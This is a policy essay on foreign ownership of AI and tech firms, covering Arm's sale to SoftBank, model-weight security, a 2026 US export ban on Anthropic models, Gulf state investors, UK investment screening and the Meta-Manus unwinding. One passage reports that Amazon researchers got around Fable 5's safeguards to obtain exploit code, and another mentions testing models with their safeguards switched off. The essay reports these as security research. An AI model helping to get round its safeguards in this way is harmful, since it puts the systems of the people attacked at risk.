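The three economists estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were of this kind. They leave open whether society loses overall, since the hope of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start drug companies. *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a critique by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, calls the evidence strongly suggestive but not definitive. It also points out that only about a fifth of acquired projects continue, regardless of who buys them, and that few of those would reach patients.

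None of this depends on the buyer's nationality. A British drug company has the same motive as an American one to shelve a British rival's product. A rule against foreign buyers would therefore miss much of the problem, and competition law is the better tool for it.

Drug acquisitions are also only loosely comparable to AI ones. A drug company can shelve a molecule and rely on patents to stop others from making it. If an AI buyer shelves a project, its researchers will probably leave and start again elsewhere. Even among the drug firms, only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer. An AI buyer is more likely to fold the team into its own laboratory, as Google eventually did with DeepMind. The research then continues, but customers have one fewer independent developer to choose from.

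### Are early sales worse than late ones?

Connell and Reddy think politicians, who tend to get upset when a foreign company buys a large, famous firm, should worry more about the sale of young ones. Cambridge Judge Business School, summarising their report, calls the sale of early-stage firms "arguably more damaging" than the loss of mature ones such as Arm. A mature firm already has its workforce and suppliers in Britain, and its price reflects profits that buyers can see. When a young firm is sold, most of its hiring is still to come and may happen in another country.

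The school's list of damaging early sales includes DeepMind, the gene-sequencing firm Solexa and the travel site Skyscanner. It also includes Neptune Energy, which is a strange choice because it is an oil and gas producer.

Connell and Reddy blame the way venture capital works. A fund usually lasts 10 to 13 years, but its managers must raise a new one about every three years, so they need to show investors successes quickly. Selling a company outright gives the fund all its money at once. If the company goes public instead, the fund normally has to agree not to sell most of its shares for a time, and a large sale later can push the price down. A big corporation may pay well for an unprofitable start-up because it can sell the technology through its own channels. American start-ups face the same pressure, but they have a larger home market and many more domestic buyers.

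Garnsey and Mohr's records fit this account. About 80% of the Cambridge firms that were sold had fewer than 50 employees at the time, and the odds of a sale were almost six times higher for firms with venture capital. But venture funds and corporate buyers both look for promising firms, so the funds did not necessarily cause all of those sales.

There is less evidence for the claim about lasting harm. In a note to their report, Connell and Reddy count the large science and technology companies that came out of Cambridge. In the early 2000s, four had at least 1,000 employees: Arm, Autonomy, Domino Printing Sciences and Cambridge Silicon Radio. By 2021 none of the four was independent, and only Arm, Abcam and Darktrace were that large, even though the local technology economy had grown several times larger. The American company Danaher bought Abcam in 2023, and Darktrace had received a takeover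 offer when the report came out.

That record suggests that few young firms are growing large enough to replace the old ones, despite the city's many start-ups. But the four companies from the early 2000s were already large when they were sold. Autonomy, for example, had 2,700 employees when Hewlett-Packard bought it for about £7 billion in 2011. Hewlett-Packard wrote off most of the price a year later. The count is therefore at least as much evidence of losing mature firms as of selling young ones early. Connell and Reddy do not estimate how much output or tax Britain lost, or compare firms that sold early with similar firms that stayed independent.

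They also draw lessons from British companies that did grow large, such as Dyson, Sage and Renishaw. Many of these avoided venture capital by funding themselves from early revenue, often from customers who paid them to develop something. This is sensible advice for a maker of scientific instruments, but it would not have worked for DeepMind, which had almost nothing to sell. No customer is going to pay a new company billions of pounds to train a model that may not work. Their proposal to let founders keep extra votes when their companies list in London is more relevant, since an AI laboratory could then sell most of its shares to pay for computing power without its founders losing control.

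An early sale clearly moves more of a firm's future to the buyer, but I think it is unproven that the country loses more this way than when a mature company is sold. That depends on how many of the young firms would have survived, which cannot be determined from the Cambridge count.

### Arm under SoftBank

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies for use in their own chips. It grew out of Acorn Computers in Cambridge and listed in London and New York in 1998. In July 2016 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank offered £17 a share, or about £24 billion. Arm told its shareholders that this was 43% above the shares' latest closing price and 41% above their all-time high. Shareholders approved the offer with about 95% of the votes cast, according to ITPro's *ARM shareholders approve SoftBank takeover*.

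Lord Myners, a former City minister, called SoftBank's purchase of Arm an example of Britain "selling out of our winners". He described SoftBank as unfocused and deep in debt, and complained that decisions about Arm would now be made in Tokyo, according to BusinessDay. Eileen Burbidge, who advised the Treasury, thought the purchase was a great deal.

SoftBank made binding promises when it bought Arm. Britain's Takeover Panel had tightened its rules after Pfizer's vague assurances over AstraZeneca, and from 2015 a bidder could give a binding promise called a "post-offer undertaking". The bidder has to report in writing on its progress, and the panel can appoint a supervisor, according to Fortune (2016). SoftBank undertook to double Arm's British workforce within five years, employ more people abroad and keep the headquarters in Cambridge for the same period, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2016).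 It also promised to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7%, so that it could not meet the hiring target with low-paid jobs, according to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May*.

SoftBank's target was to increase Arm's British workforce from about 1,750 to 3,494 by September 2021. Arm had 3,004 British employees by October 2020, according to Technology News' *Arm scrambling to meet pledge to double UK headcount* (2020). It had added 262 in the previous year and needed another 490 in the next eleven months, so it would have had to hire about twice as fast. It is unclear whether it met the target. Still, Arm had increased its British staff by about 70% in four years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a foreign owner always shrinks the local operation. Some of that hiring would have happened anyway, and SoftBank had a legal reason to do it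 in Britain.

In September 2020, with a year of the undertakings left, SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to the American chip company Nvidia for $40 billion. Hermann Hauser, who helped to found Arm, told the BBC that this was "an absolute disaster for Cambridge, the U.K., and Europe". Fortune (2020) reports that he expected the headquarters to move to America but was more worried about Arm's customers. Chipmakers license Arm's designs because Arm does not favour any of them. Nvidia competes with many of them, so its ownership would have put that neutrality in doubt. The 2016 sale had not raised this problem because SoftBank made no competing chips.

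When Nvidia tried to buy Arm from SoftBank, it promised to keep Arm independent and invest in it. Fortune (2021) reported that some of Nvidia's rivals said they would invest in Arm if regulators blocked the deal. AIwire reported that Britain's competition authority concluded the purchase would reduce competition, and regulators elsewhere were also examining it. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022. British ministers had also been considering national security, but Shoosmiths' *Nvidia/Arm* notes that they no longer had to reach a view once the deal ended.

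SoftBank floated Arm in 2023 and kept the great majority of the shares. The British government had hoped for a London listing, but Arm chose to list only in New York, according to Martinez in *Softbank's Arm dashes hopes for London listing*.

### What would a veto in 2016 have cost?

In June 2026 Peter Kyle, the British business secretary, said he would have blocked the sale of Arm to SoftBank if he had been in government. Arm was by then worth £285 billion, almost twelve times what SoftBank had paid. Kyle argued that it could have been the largest company on the London Stock Exchange (Jack, *I'd have vetoed foreign sale of UK tech giant, says Business Secretary*).

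A veto would have immediately cost Arm's shareholders money. The company was worth about £17 billion before the offer, and if the price had returned to that level, they would have lost a premium of roughly £7 billion. Nobody was proposing to compensate them, and it is difficult to see why pension funds and other savers should have paid for an industrial policy.

Whether they would have gained in the long run depends on how Arm would have done and what they did with SoftBank's cash. The table below ignores dividends and tax.

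| Outcome for the 2016 shareholders | Value of their holding in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| They sell, and earn 7% a year on the cash | About £47 billion |
| They sell, and earn 15% a year on the cash | About £95 billion |
| They keep Arm, and it stays at its value before the offer | £17 billion |
| They keep Arm, and it reaches a fifth of its actual value | £57 billion |
| They keep Arm, and it reaches its actual value | £285 billion |

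With hindsight, the veto looks good. An independent Arm would have needed to reach only a sixth of its actual value to beat cash earning 7%, or a third to beat cash earning 15%. But some of the gain would have gone to foreign investors. If British investors had held half the shares, they would have missed out on at most about £119 billion compared with the 7% case.

Nobody could have foreseen this rise in Arm's value in 2016. SoftBank had not foreseen it by 2020 either, when it agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, only a quarter more than the $32 billion it had paid. Nearly all of the increase came afterwards, as demand for AI chips rose sharply. heise online's *ARM* describes data centres as the main source of Arm's recent growth, helped by the first processor that Arm has made and sold itself.

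Most of the £285 billion also reflects profits that investors expect Arm to make in future. Arm reported a pre-tax profit of $960 million for the year to March 2026, on revenue of $4.9 billion, so investors were paying about 400 times its yearly profit. At Britain's 25% rate, corporation tax on all of that profit would be about £180 million a year before any reliefs. Britain mainly missed the rise in the share price. It can still tax what Arm earns there, since the company remains British and keeps its base in Cambridge.

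My guess is that an independent Arm would have captured a good part of the growth, probably enough to be worth more than the cash SoftBank paid, but less than the full £285 billion. Arm already had the designs, the engineers and the customers in 2016, and SoftBank did not create the demand for AI. But a private owner could let Arm hire heavily without worrying about the next set of results. Investors in London, whom Connell and Reddy describe as keener on dividends than on growth, might have resisted that spending. They might also have valued the same business less highly, although Connell and Reddy call the evidence of a London discount mixed.

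It would also have had to stay independent. Once its shares had fallen back by 30%, it would have attracted other bidders, perhaps a chipmaker with worse intentions than SoftBank's, and ministers would have had to block them as well. Kyle seems to see the difficulty, because he said in the same interview that he did not want to rely on his powers to block deals and would rather give companies reasons to stay.

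## Does foreign ownership put a country's security or its access to AI at risk?

Selling an AI firm to a foreign buyer can make a country less secure, even at a good price. The new owner might copy the firm's models, read its users' data, withdraw the service or change what the firm builds. All of these can also happen without a foreign shareholder, through a supplier, an employee or the government of the firm's home state. Anyone opposing a foreign buyer on security grounds therefore has to show that the change of owner increases the risk.

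### Model weights and know-how

Full foreign ownership of an AI firm adds to the security risk because it gives the buyer control of the firm's model weights and researchers. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model without its developer. A foreign company that bought all of Corbel, the imaginary British firm, could copy the weights to its own machines on the first day. It could also move the researchers, who know which experiments failed and could save another laboratory months of work. A fund with 5% of the shares and no right to technical information could do neither.

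Governments can restrict such transfers whoever owns the firm. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, and most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Britain could write a similar rule for Corbel, though it would be hard to enforce against a foreign parent once the files had left the country.

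A country can also lose weights and know-how without a sale, when hackers steal files or researchers change jobs. Some developers give their weights away, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI promised to do with Kimi K3, a very large model it launched in July 2026. British and American government testers tried K3 on a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to break through. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed 28.5. A foreign government can therefore get a fairly capable model for free, and would need to buy a laboratory or steal from one only to reach the frontier.

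### Users' data

People tell AI systems a great deal, and companies give them confidential documents and code. A foreign owner with full control of an AI firm could ask for its records of this information, within the limits of data-protection law. A sale can also give courts in the buyer's country a new way to obtain the data. This matters most when the firm holds sensitive records, as DeepMind did when it worked with British hospitals.

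Most countries have no frontier AI firm, so their people already send their data to foreign ones. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 model, so it can investigate misuse. A British law firm that uses Fable leaves a month of its work with an American company, and American courts can order American companies to hand over records they hold abroad. British shareholders in Anthropic would not change that, but a contract that keeps the data on the customer's own servers would help much more.

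### The June 2026 ban

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the American government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

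Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans too. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's other models kept working. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the two new models without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that these users had no contractual remedy.

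Researchers at Amazon had set off the dispute by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, but it listed the models, so others can check the claim.

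The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons for sending it.

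*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

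The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. It had given the opposite advice about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers.

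On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

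Anthropic had to make concessions first. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

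### Would a domestic firm have been safer?

Even if Singapore's GIC had owned every share in Anthropic, American export law would still have bound the company.

If Britain had had its own version of Fable, built by Corbel and running on machines in Britain, the Commerce Department could not have ordered Corbel to switch it off, and British hospitals and banks would have kept their service. Washington could still have put pressure on Corbel, most obviously by restricting the sale of new chips, but that would have taken longer, and the chips already in Britain would have kept working. Britain would therefore have been more secure, though the gain would have been much smaller if Corbel rented its computing power from an American cloud company, as an independent DeepMind probably would have.

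Corbel's protection would come from its location and the law that governs it, and a foreign takeover can change both. If an American company bought Corbel and moved the weights to California, American export law would apply to them. A British hospital would then be a foreign customer, and the Commerce Department could cut off its access with a single letter. A country can therefore lose access after a sale even when the buyer wants to keep serving it.

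Losing a model for 19 days did limited harm. Some businesses had to stop work that depended on Fable, but older models remained available. A longer ban would do more harm, because cyber defence increasingly depends on the best models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. One attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, describe the danger as mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions today exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

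A country that loses access to closed models can fall back on open-weight models like Kimi K3. Nobody can switch off a copy already running on the country's own machines, although China could stop its companies from releasing new models. K3 is also well behind the best closed models on the hardest tasks. In a test on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the flaws.

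After the ban, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Some European lawmakers called the United States' power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to other countries in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains the politics well, but it makes independence look easier than it is. A navigation satellite works for years after launch, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so a country would have to keep paying for new models to stay independent.

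### Influence over what the firm builds

A full owner decides what a laboratory works on, as Google did when it merged DeepMind with its Californian AI group. A foreign owner might drop work that matters to the host country, such as speech recognition for a minority language or tools for its health service. It might also set rules for what a model says about the owner's government. An owner could do these things without bad intentions, because a parent company will naturally put its largest markets first.

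The firm's home state can have a similar influence without owning anything. Anthropic's new filter, which came out of talks with one government, changed the product for customers in every country. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at first, also at Washington's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks before the general release on 9 July, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

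These changes may well have made the models safer. But foreign governments had no formal part in the talks, and buying shares would not have given them one. Those governments would probably have more influence by regulating what companies may sell in their countries, provided those markets are large enough for the companies to care.

### Foreign states as shareholders in American laboratories

Several foreign states already own part of the American laboratories. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 set up MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

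Singapore and Qatar have invested heavily in Anthropic. The Singaporean state investor GIC and the American fund Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). MGX was among the co-leaders. In May, GIC co-led a $65 billion round in which MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, were significant investors, according to GIC (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority took part in both rounds and had first invested in September 2025, Zawya reported.

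The companies name these investors but do not publish what each one paid. The terms of Anthropic's rounds set a rough upper limit on the state funds' combined stake from those rounds. New investors bought about 7.1% of the company in September 2025, 7.9% in February and 6.7% in May. Each round reduced earlier investors' percentages, so these stakes came to about 20% of the company after the May round. The state funds shared that 20% with dozens of private investors.

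MGX was discussing an investment of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the February round, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). An investment of $500 million would have bought only about 0.13% of Anthropic.

| Company | State investors include | Who can outvote them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, GIC, Temasek | The founders, with 50.1% of general votes, and a trust that elects most of the board |
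| OpenAI | MGX | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes |

The figure for Musk comes from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class N shares generally carry none, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Class N is mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, so the state funds probably hold Class A. The founders' 50.1% leaves 49.9% for everyone else, so a fund with 1% of the Class A shares would have about half a percent of the general vote. No state fund is publicly known to have a seat on any of the three boards.

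### Why Anthropic took Gulf money

Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff it would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. But he thought it would be very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success.

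His main argument was that a company would struggle to stay at the frontier if it turned down Middle Eastern capital, which he estimated at more than $100 billion. Anthropic would offer narrow, purely financial deals to limit the investors' leverage, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

Critics saw the decision as Anthropic giving up its principles when they became expensive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasts it with the company's founding promise to put safety first. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* points out that Amodei had also argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Selling shares without control does not strictly contradict that argument, but it gives authoritarian governments part of the profits, which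 they can spend on their own AI.

If Anthropic had refused the investment, Gulf states would still have had a stake in American AI, since MGX also invested in OpenAI and xAI. This supports Amodei's case, but any AI company could use the same argument to excuse taking money from almost any investor.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker in hindsight. Even $900 million from MGX would have been only 3% of the February round, and Anthropic could almost certainly have raised that elsewhere. Qatar may have invested much more. But Amodei was writing when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, and he could not have known how easily it would raise money a year later.

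### Can a shareholder without votes have influence?

Amazon would keep most of its power over Anthropic even if it sold all its shares, because it also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells its models to customers. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the stock-market listing, and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the online marketplaces of cloud companies. If Amazon threatened to delay new capacity or promote a rival's models, Anthropic's managers would have to take it seriously.

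State funds have fewer such ties. Their most obvious source of leverage is the next funding round. Managers of a company that raises money every few months may avoid decisions that would annoy its regular investors, even if no one makes a threat. GIC helped lead two Anthropic rounds in a row, so its withdrawal would have worried other investors.

This leverage has shrunk at Anthropic, because no single fund can now threaten the company's survival by withholding money. In October 2026 Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. It listed on Nasdaq in November and raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

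But Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, nearly four times those two cash sums combined. Revenue will have to cover much of the rest. If sales disappoint and ordinary investors lose interest, a state fund with billions to invest could ask for a lot in return. OpenAI is more exposed to this pressure because it has not listed and still depends on private funding rounds.

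Data-centre deals can give an investor more control. MGX was an early backer of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, and took part in the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, as The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* reports. If the buildings are in the United States, American courts can enforce the contracts, and MGX is much like any other landlord. If they are in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government has authority over the site and could cut the power or seize the machines, along with any weights stored on them. This would be a serious risk even if MGX held no shares in the laboratory.

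Shareholders can also learn things that outsiders cannot. Large investors in private companies often negotiate access to financial information. MGX has invested in three AI laboratories that compete directly with each other, and one of its founders, G42, is an AI company. G42 would benefit from knowing how much a laboratory plans to spend and on what, but this would not let it copy a model. Investors usually lose these rights when the company goes public. CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, pays particular attention to stakes that come with a board seat or access to technical information.

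These concerns are strongest for MGX, because its chairman also advises on national security. He could combine an investment, a data-centre contract and a diplomatic request, as a pension fund could not. But the Emirates also want American chips, which Washington can refuse to sell them, so each side can put pressure on the other. In June 2026 Washington clearly had the stronger position, and MGX's shares helped Emirati users of Fable 5 no more than GIC's helped Singaporean users.

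## How can a government block or undo a foreign acquisition of an AI firm?

A government that objects to a foreign takeover has to intervene in the deal, ideally before it closes. Britain does this under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022. The Act applies to companies of any turnover, so it can cover sales like DeepMind's, which was not reviewed in 2014.

### Selling Corbel to an American buyer

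Suppose Corbel, the imaginary British firm, has 40 employees and sells AI software that detects intruders on computer networks. An American technology company offers to buy it.

The buyer must notify the government in advance if Corbel works in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, such as defence, energy or quantum technology. AI is on the list, but the *Specification of Qualifying Entities* regulations (2021) cover only firms that research or develop it for cyber security, advanced robotics, or identifying and tracking people, objects or events. Corbel sells cyber security software, so its buyer has to notify. The buyer of a company that trained only a general-purpose chatbot might not have to. The regulations also require the firm to carry out the listed activity in Britain.

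Ministers plan to drop "off-the-shelf" AI from the compulsory list and focus on firms that develop or modify advanced AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The change still needed secondary legislation in late September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, and the old definition applies until that legislation passes.

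Whether the buyer must give notice also depends on the size of its stake. It must do so when its shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50% or reach 75%, or when its votes let it pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. If the American company first bought 20% of Corbel with ordinary voting rights, it would not have to give notice. It would have to give notice before raising its stake to 30%, and again before buying the rest.

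In the UK, a deal that needed approval but closed without it is void. The government can also fine the buyer up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, but it has never fined anyone for failing to notify, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

Officials took an average of 11 working days last year to accept a compulsory notice as complete. They then have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full review, and they used 29 on average, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). A call-in starts another period of 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45, and then again if the buyer agrees. Reviews that ended in an order took an average of 69 working days from call-in. At that pace, Corbel would wait about 109 working days, or five months, for a decision with conditions attached.

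Officials look at what someone could do with Corbel's technology, who the buyer is and how much control it would get, as Michelmores' *National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains. During the review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from going ahead with the deal, for example by handing over source code. The review ends in clearance or in a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the sale or unwind it. The conditions might require Corbel's buyer to keep certain work in Britain, restrict access to sensitive data or tell the government before moving the model weights.

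The minister can also call in deals that buyers did not have to notify. The minister must do so within six months of learning of the deal and normally within five years of its completion. Lewis Silkin's *National Security And Investment Act 2021* notes that the five-year limit does not protect buyers who ignored a duty to notify. Because the minister can call in other deals too, some buyers notify voluntarily, as 147 did last year.

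Ministers can use any of these powers only if there is a risk to national security. If they feared only that Corbel would one day be worth a hundred times its price, they could not stop the sale under this Act. The purely economic case for blocking the sale of Arm would fail for the same reason. But national security can be interpreted quite broadly. RUSI describes a 2025 order that required the buyer of Oxford NanoScience to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there. A similar condition could keep Corbel's service running for British hospitals, though an American parent would still have to obey American export law.

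### How often Britain intervenes

| Year to March | Notices received | Notified deals called in | Final orders | Deals blocked or unwound | AI's share of all call-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 906 | 37 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 49 | 17 | 1 | 21% |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 54 | 9 | 1 | 7% |

In the latest year officials also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which brought the total to 60. AI's 7% share was therefore about four deals, down from about twelve the year before. None of the nine final orders came under the AI heading, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). The one blocked deal was a joint venture that might have passed graphene technology to a Chinese company.

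*It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that notices have risen by 46% in two years and that Britain now receives almost four times as many as Germany. AI fell from fourth to sixth among the notified sectors despite heavy dealmaking in the field, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* (2026).

The Act applies to buyers of every nationality, including British ones, but outcomes differ sharply by the buyer's country. Buyers linked to China accounted for about 25 accepted notices (2% of the total) and 18 call-ins for full review (30%). Those linked to the United States accounted for about 350 notices and 14 call-ins. A Chinese buyer should therefore expect a full review, while an American one faces roughly a 4% chance of one. All eight deals that Britain has blocked or unwound under the Act involved buyers linked to China or Russia, according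 to Freshfields' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026).

Britain has never used the Act to block a buyer like Google, which acquired DeepMind. Ministers have the legal power to do so, but they would have to treat an American company as a security risk and accept a dispute with the US government. The June 2026 export ban gives them a stronger argument for blocking such a deal.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government announced that the unit running these reviews would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). The legal test stays the same, but a department responsible for growth might be more protective of British firms or more open to investors who want to buy them.

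### The American, European and Chinese systems

| System | What triggers review | Who decides | Grounds for blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Set levels of ownership in 17 areas, plus a power to call in other deals | A minister | National security |
| United States (CFIUS) | Foreign control of an American business, and some smaller stakes in sensitive ones | A committee led by the Treasury, with the president deciding whether to block | National security |
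| European Union, revised regulation | Foreign investment in a common list of sensitive fields, including AI | The member state concerned, after hearing from the Commission and other members | Security or public order |
| China, 2021 measures | Foreign investment in defence, and foreign control in fields such as key technologies and IT | An office at the state planning agency, run with the commerce ministry | National security |

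Formally, none of the four lets a government block a sale only because the country would lose money. But none defines national security narrowly, so a government that believes AI leadership is a matter of security can justify much of its economic policy on security grounds.

CFIUS has the widest reach over small investments because it can review a stake of any size in a sensitive business if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical information. Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can examine a completed deal years later if the parties never filed. In 2019 it pushed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had started buying in 2016. Kunlun sold it in 2020 for about $600 million, far more than it had paid.

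All 27 EU countries already have screening laws, according to Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime*. The revised EU regulation will require those laws to cover the same minimum list. It will start in January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026). The European Commission will be able to object to a sale but not block it. If a French AI firm agreed to sell itself to an American one, the French government would still decide whether to allow the sale, even if Germany complained that Europe was losing a supplier.

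The Chinese measures differ from the British and American ones most in what a company can do after a decision, because Chinese law makes the outcome of a security review final. A buyer can challenge a British order in court. American courts will not overrule the president's judgement on security, but they have required CFIUS to follow fair procedure.

### Manus

Manus began in China. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, also called Manus, that browses the internet, writes reports and does other tasks for users. Chinese investors and Silicon Valley venture funds backed the company. In July 2025 it moved to Singapore, and it laid off staff in China. By the end of the year it had $100 million in annual recurring revenue,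 growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

Meta bought Manus in late December for about $2 billion and began adding the company's technology to the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January, days after the deal closed, according to The American Bazaar (2026), but *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* attributes the January review to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

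On 27 April the review office of China's NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw the deal. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) quotes the one-sentence announcement, which gave no reasons. The American Bazaar reported that Beijing gave the companies a preliminary deadline of several weeks and wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state. Regulators also considered penalties in case a full reversal proved impossible.

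At the beginning of June, Meta cut Manus's staff off from Meta's own internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion towards a buyback at the time (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). By 19 June, three early investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, were planning to join a buyback at $2 billion, roughly what Meta had paid, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026).

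On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again under its original founders. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and joined by the three early investors, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Manus did not disclose the valuation, but it had been seeking $4 billion, according to earlier reports cited in China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). If the buyback went ahead at $2 billion and the new round valued Manus at $4 billion, Beijing's order moved a gain of about $2 billion from Meta to the people who had sold it the company.

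### How Beijing reached a company in Singapore

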